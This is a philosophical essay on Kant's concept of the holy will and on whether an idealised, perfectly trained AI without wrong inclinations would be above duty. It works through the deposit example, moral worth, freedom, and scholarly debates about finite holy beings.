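# The Holy Will and Whether a Perfectly Trained AI Would Be Beyond Duty

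## Kant's account of the will and the question it raises about AI

In the moral philosophy of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), a holy will is a will whose maxims, the principles it acts on, necessarily agree with the moral law. Kant's main example is God. Human beings have no such will: they can see what morality requires and still want something else, so morality reaches them as a set of commands, and they have duties. For a holy will, Kant wrote in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), "the ought is out of place" (4:414), because such a will already does of its own accord what the ought would demand. Three years later Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason*, placed it above obligation and duty altogether (5:32). (The numbers give volume and page in the Academy edition, the standard German text of Kant's works.)

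Bojanowski's *Is Perfect AI Angelic?* applies the same doctrine to artificial intelligence. It begins with self-driving cars, which have no selfish interests to distract them, no competing inclinations and no temptations. They may therefore look like Kant's angelic agent, who is perfectly rational and necessarily does what is right. Bojanowski thinks this likeness is an illusion. Whether that is correct depends on what Kant meant by a will and by duty, and on why he thought some wills have no duties.

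### Will, maxim, law and inclination

Kant writes at 4:412 that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to the *representation* of laws. He calls this capacity a will. A dropped stone falls according to the law of gravitation without any idea of that law. Someone who returns a borrowed book because she thinks people should return what they borrow also behaves in a regular way, but her grasp of the rule helps produce the action. The definition does not mention human beings, so it does not explicitly exclude machines. However, good behaviour alone is not enough to meet it, since a stone's behaviour also conforms perfectly to laws.

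A maxim is the principle on which an agent actually acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives its general form as "I will A in C in order to" bring about E, where A is a type of act, C a type of circumstance and E an end. "I will overcharge customers who don't know the prices, in order to earn more" is a maxim. A maxim can be bad, and the agent may know it. Kant describes a man who resolves to avenge every injury while clearly seeing that this could not be a rule for every rational being (5:19).

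The moral law is the principle, valid for every rational being, of acting only on maxims that one can will as universal laws. For human beings it takes the form of the categorical imperative (4:421), a command that holds whatever one happens to want. Kant says the law applies to all finite beings that have reason and will, and to God as well (5:32). A holy being would therefore be subject to the moral law even if it had no duties. Kant holds that a perfectly good will would stand under objective laws just as much as ours does (4:414), but these laws would not be imperatives for it.

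The difference comes from inclination, a habitual desire that arises from feeling and need rather than reason. Kant holds that our desires depend on sensation, so an inclination always indicates a need (4:413n). Inclinations include love of honour and sympathy for other people, and Kant grants that both can deserve praise and encouragement. A competing inclination is one that pulls against what the moral law requires. Human beings have many of these, and Kant says they feel a "powerful counterweight" to duty in their needs and inclinations (4:405).

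At 4:412–413 Kant compares two conditions of the will. If reason determines the will without exception, whatever the agent recognises as objectively necessary is also subjectively necessary, so seeing that an action is good settles what she does. If she also responds to incentives that do not always agree with reason, the action is still objectively necessary, but whether she will do it is contingent. For her the law is a constraint. Kant calls this constraint *Nötigung* ("necessitation"), and every "ought" expresses it. A duty is an action that the law requires of a will subject to necessitation.

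### The honest shopkeeper

An action can agree with duty without being done because of duty. Kant gives the example of a merchant who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that even a child pays no more than anyone else (4:397). The merchant serves his customers honestly and so acts in conformity with duty. But this gives us no ground to believe that he acts *from* duty, which would mean charging the fair price because honesty requires it. In a busy trade, his own advantage requires the same price, and that is enough to explain his conduct.

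The trouble with the shopkeeper is that his motive and his duty coincide by luck, not so much that he is greedy. If cheating paid better, the same motive would lead him to cheat. Kant had already said in the preface that conformity to the moral law is "only contingent and precarious" when the action is not done for the sake of the law (4:390).

Kant next considers people so sympathetic that they delight in spreading joy, with no thought of vanity or gain. Their help conforms to duty and is amiable, but Kant holds that it has no true moral worth (4:398). Moral worth is the value an action has because of its motive, and for Kant that motive is duty. He then imagines such a person overcome by a grief that has extinguished all his sympathy. The man rouses himself and helps anyway, solely from duty, and his action now has genuine moral worth for the first time.

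Many readers have found this perverse, since we do not usually think less of people for helping a friend out of affection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's defenders answer that he does not object to warm feelings and asks only that considerations of duty be sufficient reasons for the agent, whatever else she feels. This answer covers the affectionate friend, provided she would also have helped without the affection. It is less clear how it helps with an agent to whom considerations of duty do not apply.

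### The chain from temptation to worth

Take the competing inclinations away entirely, and an argument seems to follow from the definitions:

1. If an agent has no competing inclinations, the moral law has nothing in it to overcome, and so does not constrain it.
2. If the law does not constrain an agent, the agent has no duties.
3. An agent with no duties cannot act from duty. Nor can it have virtue, which in Kant's sense is the moral strength of a human will in doing its duty against obstacles.
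4. An action has moral worth because the agent does it from duty. So what moral worth could this agent's actions have?

The argument implies that a being that cannot go wrong would have no moral worth, and so less than an ordinary person who resists a bribe. This is hard to accept, and it looks absurd when applied to God, whom Kant himself treats as the archetype of the good (4:408). Either some step in the argument is weaker than it seems, or moral worth is not the only kind of moral goodness.

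Each link needs its own test. An agent with no competing inclination today may acquire one tomorrow, whereas Kant describes a holy will as *incapable* of any maxim that conflicts with the moral law (5:32), so it is doubtful that merely lacking temptation makes a will holy. The step from "no constraint" to "no duty" seems safe, because it follows from what Kant means by duty, but the law still applies, which raises the question of what role it has for an agent it does not constrain. Whether such an agent could have virtue depends largely on whether moral strength requires something to resist. The last link treats duty as the only source of worth, but when Kant introduces duty at 4:397, he says that its concept contains that of a good will "under certain subjective limitations and hindrances". This wording suggests that a good will could exist without the hindrances, and that duty is the form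 it takes in creatures who have them.

### The perfectly trained AI

The same chain of reasoning applies to a machine only if the machine satisfies its first premise. A perfectly trained AI is an idealisation, like a frictionless plane: an AI whose training has left it with no tendency to want or do what morality forbids. Whether any actual training could produce such a system is a separate and partly empirical question. The word "want" is provisional, because an inclination in Kant's sense arises from feeling and need, and an AI may have neither.

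Developers shape an AI model's conduct through training rather than by writing out a list of rules. *The persona selection model*, by the AI company Anthropic, explains that a language model first learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that further training then promotes some kinds of response and suppresses others. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes one common method, which scores each of the model's outputs and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring responses more probable.

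This kind of training affects what a model says about morality as well as how it acts. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on answers revised under a Kantian-style constitution, and the model came to endorse the matching statements about duty. A perfectly trained AI might therefore tell us that it has duties, but that statement would also be a product of its training and would not show that the chain breaks.

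### Four agents and one deposit

Kant illustrates this with a man who has made it his maxim to increase his fortune by every safe means. The man holds a deposit, money that somebody left with him for safekeeping, and the owner has died and left no record of it (5:27). Kant asks whether it could be a law that everyone may deny a deposit that nobody can prove. He answers that such a law would annihilate itself, because there would then be no deposits. Nobody would hand over money on those terms. The man therefore may not keep the deposit. Commentators disagree about exactly how the test produces this verdict, but the comparison below relies only on the verdict.

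The deposit example separates motives more clearly than the shopkeeper example does. The shopkeeper profited from being honest, but nobody will ever find out if the person holding the deposit keeps it. Keeping the money is therefore the prudent choice, and prudence cannot explain why anyone would return it.

Suppose that four agents each hold such a deposit, and that each returns it to the heirs.

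A tempted person is in debt and badly wants the money. She knows she could safely keep it, but she gives it back from duty, because she knows she has no right to it.

A kindly person is not tempted to keep a dead owner's money. He enjoys picturing the relief of the owner's children and gladly hands the money over.

A holy being recognises that returning the deposit is good and wills to return it, and it cannot adopt a contrary maxim. Because people do not leave money with God for safekeeping, the example requires a finite holy being, which is a limited, created being that nothing could ever tempt to break the moral law.

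The machine is a perfectly trained AI that manages accounts. Its training always favoured returning deposits, and it returns this one as it would any other.

An observer would see four identical payments and could not use them to rank the agents morally, because Kant says moral worth depends on inner principles "which one does not see" (4:407). An heir who cared only about getting the money would choose the holy being or the machine, and might worry a little about the kindly man, who could one day come to sympathize more with a needier family. By the standard of 4:398–399, the tempted woman ranks first, and the kindly man earns praise but not esteem. The holy being is hard to place in this second ranking because Kant treats holiness as the model that finite beings can only approach without end (5:32), but a holy being cannot meet the condition that earns the tempted woman her credit.

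The machine is even harder to classify. It has no inclination to keep the money, like the holy being, but its good conduct comes from a disposition it did not choose, like the kindly man's. Its trainers gave it that disposition, as nature and upbringing gave him his. It may also differ from all three if no representation of a law plays any part in what it does.

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, compares AI with a grocer who has refrained from inflating prices for so many years that the habit has become automatic. Sanwoolu argues that we still recognise the grocer's conduct as moral because human beings have the capacity for moral deliberation and autonomy. An AI has no such capacity, so equally regular fairness does not make it a moral agent, although developers can still use Kant's principle to guide what it does. Bojanowski goes further, arguing that present deep learning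 systems cannot act even in accordance with duty, as Kant's shopkeeper does, because they have no moral consciousness. This argument does not address artificial general intelligence.

If either of them is right, the machine does not belong in the ranking with the other three at all, even in last place. A defender of the machine would have to show that it shares more with the holy being than a perfect record, and whether it does depends on what makes a will holy.

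## What makes a will holy

Kant's definitions of the holy will between 1785 and 1788 differ slightly. In the *Groundwork*, he first describes a will whose volition is of itself necessarily in harmony with the law (4:414). He later defines a holy, absolutely good will as one whose maxims necessarily harmonise with the laws of autonomy, where autonomy is reason's giving of the law (4:439). In the second *Critique*, he describes a holy will as incapable of any maxim that conflicts with the moral law (5:32), and later defines holiness as the perfect accordance of the will with that law (5:122).

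The important word is "necessarily". Kant omits it at 5:122 but must still mean it there, because he adds that no rational being of the sensible world is capable of holiness at any moment of its existence. People do sometimes act rightly and, for all anyone can tell, sometimes from the right motive. If accordance required only that, some people would be holy at those moments. They are not, because even then their wills do not exclude every other maxim.

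Necessity alone does not make a will holy either. A bank vault with a time lock cannot release a deposit early, but that does not make it honest. For Kant, only the representation of the good can determine a perfectly good will (4:414), so the necessity must come from the agent's grasp of what is good. This holds even for God. According to Georg Ludwig Collins's notes on Kant's lectures of 1784–85, translated in *Kant's Concept of the Holy Will* (Bresolin 2024), the divine will is holy because it complies with the objective law, and God's own subjective law is not the foundation of morality (27:264). Calling God holy therefore describes God, and does not just mean that whatever God wills counts as right.

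At 4:439 Kant defines the holy will in terms of its maxims, but at 5:79 he says that the concept of a maxim applies only to finite beings and not to the divine will. Bresolin follows the Kant scholars Robert Stern and H. J. Paton in attributing this apparent conflict to an ambiguity in the word "maxim." It can mean simply the principle on which an agent acts, and a holy will can have maxims in this sense. It can also mean a principle that is valid only for one person, given that person's particular wants, and a holy will has no such principles. The definitions make sense if "maxim" has the broader meaning.

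Kant treats freedom from temptation as a consequence of holiness, and none of these definitions mentions it. He denies that human beings could reach a state in which agreement with the law was an unshakable part of their nature, but says that if we did, the law would cease to be a command for us, because we could never be tempted to be untrue to it (5:82). Freedom from temptation does not prove that a will is holy, since a person may be untempted only because nobody has ever offered him a bribe.

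Even in the forward direction, the definitions are incomplete, because they do not say what inclinations a holy will has, or whether it has any. A desire is not a maxim, so the definitions leave open whether a will that cannot choose wrongly could still feel drawn to do wrong.

### Does a holy will have inclinations?

A holy will might have no inclinations at all (the absence reading). It might have inclinations that always agree with the law (the harmony reading). Or it might have inclinations that sometimes conflict with the law but that reason necessarily overrules (the override reading). Suppose each being holds money entrusted to it by someone who has since died. The being without inclinations feels nothing towards the money. The harmonious being likes giving it back. The being whose reason overrules its inclinations would like to keep the money but is certain to return it.

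The absence reading fits God. Inclinations imply needs, and Kant says the supreme head of the realm of ends, his imagined community of rational beings under common laws, must be fully independent, with no needs and no limits on the powers its will requires (4:434). Kant also says that respect for the law arises when the law humbles a being's sensibility, its capacity to be affected through feeling. God has no sensibility and so cannot feel this respect (5:76). Bresolin reports Henry Allison's view that a perfectly good will can have no conflict between inclination and morality because sensory experience does not affect it.

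The absence reading, however, does not work as a definition of a holy will. The passages at 4:414, 4:439 and 5:32 do not require a holy will to lack inclinations, so their absence seems instead to explain how God meets the definition. Lacking inclinations is also not enough to make a will holy, since a stone has none either.

The best evidence for the harmony reading is Kant's discussion of the commandment to love God and one's neighbour. He takes it to mean that we should *like* doing what the law requires. A creature that thoroughly liked obeying every moral law could not even have a desire that tempted it to deviate (5:83). Its respect for the law would have turned into love, and its morality would have "passed subjectively into holiness" (5:84). So Kant applies the word "holiness" to the condition of an agent that has likings, all of which agree with the law.

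Kant then argues that no creature can reach this condition. A creature always depends on something else for its complete satisfaction, so it is never quite free from desires and inclinations. Because these rest on physical causes and the moral law has an entirely different source, they can never agree with the law *on their own* (5:84). This argument concerns what creatures can attain. It does not show that a being that did reach the condition would fall short of holiness.

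The phrase "of themselves" also implies that the harmony reading needs something to guarantee that inclination agrees with the law. If a being's inclinations agreed with it by luck, the being would be only a more fortunate version of the kindly man. The obvious candidate for the guarantee is reason. In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797), Kant allows the term "rational inclination" for a habitual desire that is the effect, not the cause, of an interest of reason (6:213). A being whose habitual desires were all of this sort would like returning deposits because it saw that returning them was right. Kant offers the term as a concession to ordinary usage and does not connect it with holiness in that passage, so applying it to the holy will is a repair made on his behalf. The repair also brings the harmony reading close to the absence reading, because such a being would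 have no inclinations in the usual sense of desires that come from feeling and need.

The override reading has some support in the *Groundwork*. Kant says there that when reason determines the will without exception, the will chooses only what reason recognises as good "independently of inclination" (4:412). That could describe an agent who has inclinations but never acts on the basis of them. But Kant's later texts rule this reading out. He says that overcoming a contrary desire always requires some sacrifice and self-compulsion (5:84), and a holy will is supposed to need no self-compulsion. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, also from 1797, he says that nothing can even tempt a finite holy being to violate its duty (6:383). He adds in the same paragraph that human morality at its highest stage, even with perfectly pure motives, would still be only virtue, and that poets personify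 this state as the wise man. An agent who always overcomes its inclinations matches this description, so it is virtuous rather than holy.

It is also unclear why reason would *necessarily* overcome opposing incentives. Sudakov (2021), in *The Embodied Practical Ideal*, quotes a note from *Religion within the Bounds of Bare Reason* (1793) in which Kant calls reason's ability to master all such incentives through the mere idea of a law "absolutely inexplicable" (6:59n). If we cannot explain how reason does this, we are not in a position to say that it could not have failed.

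A created being could be holy in the way the absence reading describes only if it had no sensibility. If it had sensibility, it could be holy only if something guaranteed that its desires agreed with the moral law, and Kant thinks nothing in the physical causes of desires guarantees this. The override reading describes the condition closest to ordinary human life, but that condition is not holiness.

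### Freedom without the ability to do wrong

Kant thinks a holy being returns the deposit freely even though it cannot keep it. He rejects the common view that a choice is free only if the agent could have chosen otherwise.

Kant distinguishes the will (*Wille*), which as practical reason gives the law, from choice (*Willkür*), which adopts maxims. He says that only choice can properly count as free, because the will in the strict sense gives a law for maxims and does not relate directly to actions (6:226). Choice is free in the negative sense that sensuous impulses do not determine it, and in the positive sense that pure reason can be practical of itself, that is, can move an agent to act without help from inclination (6:213–214). Kant does not mention an ability to do wrong in either sense, and he refuses to define freedom of choice as a capacity to choose for or against the law (6:226).

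Kant gives two reasons for not defining freedom by the possibility of choosing against the law. First, we know from experience that people often choose against the law, but accepting this fact is different from using it to define freedom. Second, the capacity to follow the law that one's own reason gives is a power, while the possibility of departing from that law is a lack of power, and Kant asks how anyone could define a power by the lack of it (6:227).

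Arithmetic is a rough parallel. People who can add sometimes get sums wrong, but nobody would define the ability to add as the ability to get sums right *or* wrong. Someone who could not make a mistake would be no worse at adding for it.

Kant gives the example of a man so resolute that he will not give up a pleasure he has decided on, however much it harms him. When he finds that it would make him neglect an official duty or a sick father, he gives it up at once, though very reluctantly. Kant says the man proves his freedom in the highest degree by being unable to resist the voice of duty (6:382n). His reluctance means he is not holy. But if his inability to resist duty is the height of freedom, a holy being's inability to will wrongly can hardly count against its freedom.

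Kant's contemporaries objected to his account of freedom, in a dispute Ware reconstructs in *Kant on Freedom* (2023). In 1788 Johann August Heinrich Ulrich argued that if the moral law is the causal law of a free will, Kant has freed the will from determinism in nature but brought determinism back at a level beyond experience. The following year Karl Leonard Reinhold proposed a friendly amendment, defining the will as a capacity to choose for or against the law. Kant seemed to accept something like this in his 1792 essay on radical evil, and Leonhard Creuzer soon objected that such a choice would have no explanation and would amount to chance. In the passage at 6:226, five years after the essay, Kant seems to retreat from Reinhold's definition.

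Ware argues that Kant did not retreat from Reinhold's view, because he had never adopted it. On this interpretation, freedom is a one-way power to initiate action from oneself, which an agent can exercise only through the moral law. Human freedom is then the same in kind as the freedom of a holy will, except that ours is corruptible. Against Ulrich, Ware separates two sorts of necessity. In nature an earlier event fixes a later one, while in a free will a maxim is fixed by a ground in reason, which is not an earlier event. This leaves open whether a manufactured being's conduct could have the second sort of necessity.

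Paul Guyer, whom Ware discusses, holds instead that Kant was always committed to a freedom to choose between good and evil. If so, human freedom differs from the freedom of a holy will. The wording of 6:226–227 favours Ware, since Kant there rejects Reinhold's definition. But Ware's interpretation makes it harder to see how anyone does wrong *freely*. Ware replies that the law of a power can coexist with misuse of that power, and that Kant regards the misuse as beyond explanation. This reply does little to explain why we may blame a thief, but the problem doesn't affect the freedom of a holy will, which never misuses its power.

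Bresolin reports another objection, by the philosopher Douglas Lavin, to the holy will itself. Lavin argues that a perfectly rational will would be only a strange sort of automaton, since it cannot really go wrong. Its principles would merely describe what it does, as physical laws describe the paths of planets. Patrick Kain answers that God's will works through representations of goodness and justice, which help explain what God does. This answer seems right, but it protects an agent that cannot go wrong from the objection only if the agent's grasp of the good explains its conduct.

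### Holy beings other than God

So far God has been the only clear case of a holy will. In 1797 Kant says that moral constraint does not apply to all rational beings, since "there may also be holy beings" (6:379). He later says that for finite holy beings there is moral philosophy but no doctrine of virtue, because they do not need autocracy, which is reason's power to master opposing inclinations (6:383). He gives no example in either passage.

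Angels are the traditional candidates for what Kant's phrase describes, a being that is finite and free but cannot go wrong. One of the mottoes of Ware's book comes from the medieval theologian Anselm, who argued that the ability to sin cannot be part of the definition of free choice, because God and the good angels have free choice and cannot sin. The good angels of this tradition are finite because they are creatures.

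Nine years earlier, Kant had denied holiness only to rational beings "of the sensible world" (5:122), which leaves room for holy creatures that do not belong to it. At 5:84 he says more broadly that no creature can reach the stage of liking every moral law. A little further on, though, he says that respect for the law is the stage on which human beings stand, and "as far as we can see, every rational creature" (5:84). And when he denies that God can have respect for the law, he also denies it of "any being free from all sensibility" (5:76), as if there might be such beings besides God.

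The argument at 5:84 has a gap. It moves from a creature's dependence to its having desires, and then to the physical causes of those desires. An angel would depend on God for its existence, but that does not imply that it has a body or bodily desires. Kant's argument works for creatures like us, but he had no evident reason to extend it to every creature.

Creatures like us can approach holiness forever but never reach it. Yet Kant also says that the moral law requires holiness, and it seems unfair to require what nobody can reach. He answers that we can meet the requirement only through endless progress toward holiness, which he thinks requires us to assume that the soul is immortal (5:122). The person is never holy at any point in this progress, but God, for whom time is nothing, sees the whole endless series at once as accordance with the law (5:123). A finite holy being of the kind mentioned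 at 6:383 would not need endless progress, because nothing could ever tempt it.

### The archetype

The *Religion* seems to present a created holy being in human form. In its second part Kant describes humanity in its complete moral perfection, an ideal he calls the archetype of the moral disposition in all its purity (6:60–61). Everyone has a duty to rise to this ideal. According to Sudakov, Kant makes two claims about it surprising for an Enlightenment philosopher: the idea is present in our reason although we did not invent it, and we cannot understand how human nature could even have been receptive to it (6:61).

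Kant considers two ways such perfection might come to exist in a human being. A person might cast off evil and rise to the ideal of holiness, or the ideal might descend and take on human nature, as Christians believe the Son of God did. Kant finds the second easier to conceive (6:61–62), which fits his view that no human being becomes holy by effort.

Whether or not the archetype is holy in the sense of 6:383, there is a difficulty. Human nature includes needs, and needs bring inclinations that can conflict with the law. The Gospels describe Jesus as tempted, and a being that feels temptation but never gives in is, by the standard of 5:84, supremely virtuous rather than holy. If the archetype could not be tempted, it would be holy, but it is then doubtful what a person who is tempted could learn from its example. Sudakov reports a widespread view that Kant eliminates the archetype's divine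 nature because an entirely holy will cannot be a moral example for a weak human one. Sudakov disagrees, and reads Kant as claiming only that philosophy lacks sufficient grounds for thinking a divine nature.

The archetype is a poor test case for holiness in a created being, whoever is right about the theology. The more human it is, the less clear it is that nothing could tempt it. Kant also sets out the doctrine in the subjunctive, as Sudakov points out, and so does not assert that such a being has existed.

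### A dispute about translation

The phrase *endliche, heilige Wesen* (6:383) has recently caused a dispute in China over how to translate it, because it joins two adjectives that the second *Critique* had kept apart. Luo (2024), in *How Does the Finite Being Become Holy*, adopts "finite holy being" and argues that the question worth discussing is how a finite being could become holy at all.

According to Luo, a finite being's holiness consists in overcoming the propensity to evil that Kant describes in the *Religion* and pursuing happiness in a moral way, not in getting rid of inclination. Luo also thinks that Kant changed his mind. In the second *Critique* (1788), Kant held that finite beings cannot be holy. By the *Religion* (1793), he was trying to explain how they could be, as part of a new account of how the highest good, the union of virtue with happiness, is possible. Luo regards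 this as a development of Kant's moral philosophy, not an inconsistency.

Kant's position on finite holy beings did change. In 1788 he wrote that no creature can ever reach this stage (5:84), and it is hard to imagine him adding in the same book that there may be finite holy beings. He even explained there that *all* finite beings receive the law as an imperative because they have wants and physical motives (5:32), which leaves no room for exceptions.

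It is less clear that Kant changed his mind about human beings. He published the sentence that started the dispute four years after the *Religion*, and it contrasts finite holy beings with human beings, whose morality at its highest can be nothing more than virtue. The finite holy beings in that sentence also have no temptation to overcome, whereas Luo's must overcome a propensity to evil. Luo's beings seem closer to the wise man, the ideal that Kant says human beings should continually approach (6:383). The safest conclusion is that by 1797 Kant was willing to treat a finite holy being as conceivable but still did not think a human being could become one.

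### The only kind of holiness open to an AI

If a perfectly trained AI had a holy will at all, it would have to be a finite holy being. However well it behaved, it could not have the holiness of God. God's will agrees with the law because God lacks nothing. Bresolin cites Kant's lectures on philosophical theology for the view that the divine will comes from completeness, whereas the human will often comes from desire and need. The AI that manages accounts is not complete. People built it, it runs on hardware and electricity that others supply, and there is much it does not know and cannot do. Whatever its motives, it fails the conditions of full independence and unlimited powers that Kant sets at 4:434.

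This helps the machine's defender, who no longer has to show that the machine resembles God. A finite holy being may depend on others and be ignorant of many things. If it paid the wrong heir because of a clerical error, its will would be no less holy, since holiness concerns maxims. But Kant lists not knowing *what is good* as one reason why a will needs imperatives (4:414), so a finite holy being would have to understand what honesty requires, even if it did not know where the heirs live.

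An AI is also an odd case for Kant's claim at 5:122 that no rational being "of the sensible world" is capable of holiness. An AI is physical, so if it is a rational being at all, it seems to be one of these. But Kant's reason, given at 5:84, was that creatures have desires that arise from need. If an AI has no feelings and needs nothing for its satisfaction, it is in the sensible world without having sensibility, which is true of neither human beings nor angels. In that case his argument does not exclude the AI, even though his wording does, and it seems reasonable to give the argument more weight.

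Eliminating an AI's wrong desires would remove an obstacle to holiness, but it would not make the AI holy. Kant treats the absence of such desires as a consequence of holiness. To be holy, the AI would also need a will that rules out every wrong maxim because the AI grasps what is good. No record of good conduct could establish that it has such a will. Kant thinks a creature cannot be convinced even of its own unwavering firmness in progress towards the good (5:123n), and a developer looking at ten million correctly returned deposits is in no better position.

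## Why a holy will has no duties

A finite holy being that holds a dead man's deposit will certainly give it to the heirs. Kant nevertheless denies that it *ought* to. This can sound like permission to keep the money, as if the being were a tenant whose landlord has excused her from August's rent. Kant means something different. His argument takes up about two pages of the *Groundwork* (4:412–414), and he supplies two of its definitions later (4:439):

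1. Every imperative contains an "ought". An "ought" relates an objective law of reason to a will whose own constitution does not guarantee that it will follow that law (4:413).
2. The constitution of a holy will does guarantee this. Only the representation of the good can determine such a will, so its volition already agrees with the law (4:414).
3. A holy will therefore does not stand in the relation that an "ought" expresses, and no imperative holds for it (4:414).
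4. Obligation is the dependence of a will that is not absolutely good on the principle of autonomy, and duty is the objective necessity of an action from obligation (4:439).
5. A holy will therefore has no obligations and no duties.

The argument is valid and most of its premises are definitions, so anyone who rejects the conclusion is probably using "ought" or "duty" differently from Kant. For example, people say that God ought to keep his promises. If they mean only that keeping them is right, Kant agrees and disputes only their use of "ought".

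A holy being has no duty to return a deposit, but keeping it would still be impermissible. At 4:439 Kant calls an action permitted if it is compatible with the autonomy of the will, and impermissible if it is not. These definitions don't mention necessitation or an imperfect will, so they apply to a holy being too. The holy being's case therefore differs from that of the excused tenant, who may keep her money.

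Kant says that no imperatives hold for a holy will. This includes hypothetical imperatives, such as "Exercise, if you want to be healthy," which prescribe the means to an end that someone already has. Kant thinks that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, provided that reason has decisive influence on his actions (4:417). Many people who want to be healthy don't exercise, so they need the imperative. In a holy will, reason always has decisive influence. If such a will wants the heirs to have their money, it also looks for the heirs, and it needs no "ought" for the search either.

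### Where the human "ought" comes from

In the last part of the *Groundwork*, Kant asks why anyone should submit to the moral law. He says at 4:449 that no interest drives us to it, because an interest could not yield a categorical imperative. The "ought", he continues, is really a volition that would hold for every rational being if reason were practical in them without any hindrance. Human beings also have incentives from sensibility, so we do not always do what reason alone would do. The necessity of a moral action appears to us as an "ought" only for this reason.

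Kant develops the idea at 4:453–455. A human being can regard herself both as a member of the world of understanding, an agent who reasons, and as part of the world of sense, a creature whose desires have natural causes. If she were only a reasoning agent, all her actions would agree with the moral law, and if she were only a creature of desire, they would all follow her inclinations. Because she is both, her actions *ought* to agree with the law.

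In Kant's example, even the most wicked scoundrel, when shown cases of honesty and steadfastness, wishes that he could be like that too, although his inclinations prevent it (4:454). He also wishes to be rid of those inclinations. Kant concludes that the moral "ought" is what the man himself necessarily wills as a member of the world of understanding, and that he thinks of it as an "ought" only because he also belongs to the world of sense (4:455).

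Kant offers no evidence that every scoundrel has this wish, and the two worlds belong to a theory of appearances and things in themselves that many of his readers reject. The conditional at 4:449 doesn't seem to depend on either claim. We don't have to suppose that an agent belongs to a second world to say what she would do if reason alone determined her. When the woman in debt thinks "I ought to return this money", she has in mind the action that a holy being in her place would simply will.

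The passage also explains why the question of how pure reason can motivate would not arise for a holy will. According to Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, this question led Kant to think he had to prove that the moral law binds *us*. He did not think he had to prove the law's content, because he derives that from the idea of a law that binds every rational being unconditionally. Kant even denies that the divine will takes an interest in acting morally, because an interest belongs to a will that does not of itself always agree with reason (4:413n).

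### What obligation adds to the law

If the same law holds for God and for us, but only we have obligations, then obligation must consist of the law plus something about us. The numbered argument suggests a thin account, on which an agent is under an obligation if the law applies to her and she might not follow it.

Robert Stern gives a fuller account of obligation in the essays that Eric Wilson reviewed in *Robert Stern, Kantian Ethics* (2017). He treats it as a felt necessity that includes a thwarted desire to do otherwise. When the woman in debt tells herself that she *must* return the deposit, part of what she feels is her wish to keep it, which she will not satisfy. Stern is answering Arthur Schopenhauer's objection that obligation implies an external lawgiver with threats and punishments. He replies that the constraint comes from the relation between the agent's own reason and her inclinations.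 He does not think that what is *right* depends on this constraint, so an action can be right, and a holy will can be good, without any obligation.

Although the two accounts differ in what they imply about humans, both imply that a holy will has no duties, since it can neither fail to follow the law nor feel reluctant to follow it.

Critics of Stern point out that people can feel bound when they have no duty. In his lectures on ethics, Kant mentions a conscience that is too strong, which makes people feel obligated when they are not. People can also have a duty without feeling bound by it. Someone who visits a sick friend out of love may have a duty to go but feel no "must" at all. The feeling probably cannot explain the *authority* of a duty either. A tenant who would rather spend her wages on a holiday feels the rent as a burden, but she owes it because she signed a lease.

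Stern could reply that human beings are always liable to contrary desires, so the loving friend has a duty because she is the kind of being who might have been reluctant, whatever she feels today. This reply seems reasonable, and it brings his account closer to the thin one, since obligation now depends on what could happen rather than on what the agent feels. But his account still requires a possible contrary *desire*, while the thin account requires only a possible failure.

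### An agent that errs without temptation

Suppose an executor is by nature incapable of wanting anything that belongs to somebody else, but her judgment is fallible. She finds an unrecorded deposit and reasons, honestly but badly, that money belongs to whoever holds it if nobody can prove a claim to it. She leaves the deposit in her firm's account, and the heirs get nothing.

On the thin account, she had a duty to return the money and breached it. On Stern's account, even with the repair, she had no such duty, because she has no desire that the law could thwart and cannot acquire one. But she is not holy, since a holy being would have to understand what honesty requires. Stern's account therefore has the odd result that she acts wrongly and is not above duty, yet breaches no duty. An AI could presumably make the same mistake without any bad desire.

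Her mistake was about a kind of action, but she could also go wrong with good principles. *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens* argues that, for Kant, practical reason determines the moral status of types of act, while practical judgment identifies a particular act as belonging to a type. An executor might know that keeping deposits is wrong and still not notice that the bookkeeping entry in front of her amounts to keeping one. If a misspelled name misled her, her mistake is factual and does not count against her will, but if she missed it because she was not looking very hard, it is harder to say that her will played no part.

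Kant's text supports the thin account on this point. At 4:414 he lists ignorance of what is good as a reason for imperatives, separate from having bad maxims, and the executor's problem is ignorance.

Other passages favour Stern. When Kant introduces necessitation, he mentions incentives that do not always agree with reason (4:412–413), and at 5:32 he explains the imperative by our wants and physical motives. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* he says that one's own happiness cannot be a duty, because everyone already wants it and duty is constraint to an end that one adopts reluctantly (6:386). The executor is not reluctant. If someone explained her mistake, she would gladly pay the heirs at once, so she seems to need information rather than a command.

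The two accounts may concern different questions. The possibility of failure determines *whether* an agent has a duty, while Stern describes what having one is like for creatures who feel temptation. Kant defines necessitation as a relation between laws and a will, which can hold whether or not anybody feels it. The executor then has a duty that she does not experience as a burden, which is as ordinary as returning a borrowed umbrella is for most people.

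### Is the law still a norm?

Once the "ought" is gone, it is not obvious what role the law still has for a holy will. It might simply describe how such a will acts. Tolley (2006), in *Kant on the Nature of Logical Laws*, defends this view. For a law to be a norm, Tolley says, it must meet three conditions:

1. Those who are subject to the law can both succeed and fail in acting in accordance with it.
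2. They remain the same kind of being when they fail.
3. The law stays valid for them whether or not they actually follow it.

Traffic laws meet all three conditions. Drivers obey them only some of the time. Someone who runs a red light is a bad driver but still a driver. And the laws would still be in force even if no driver were obeying them at this moment. A stone, by contrast, cannot break the laws of geology. An object that did not fit them would be something other than a stone, rather than a stone that had failed.

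Human beings can break the moral law, as drivers can break traffic law. Experience shows that we choose against the moral law as well as for it (6:226). Our immoral acts are still human acts, and the law would hold even if nobody had ever done what it requires. A law is a norm only for those who can fail to follow it, and a holy will cannot fail, so Tolley concludes that the moral law is not a norm for such a will. It expresses what a purely rational being essentially is, and so completely describes how that being wills. Tolley quotes student notes from Kant's lectures of 1794–95, according to which God determines himself "only by the law, i.e., by himself", without any necessitation or "ought" (29:1017).

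Tolley holds that a holy will is free and autonomous because it acts without alien causes and entirely on principles that come from its own essence. The comparison with geology concerns only how the law relates to the thing it governs, and does not imply that God lacks freedom as a stone does.

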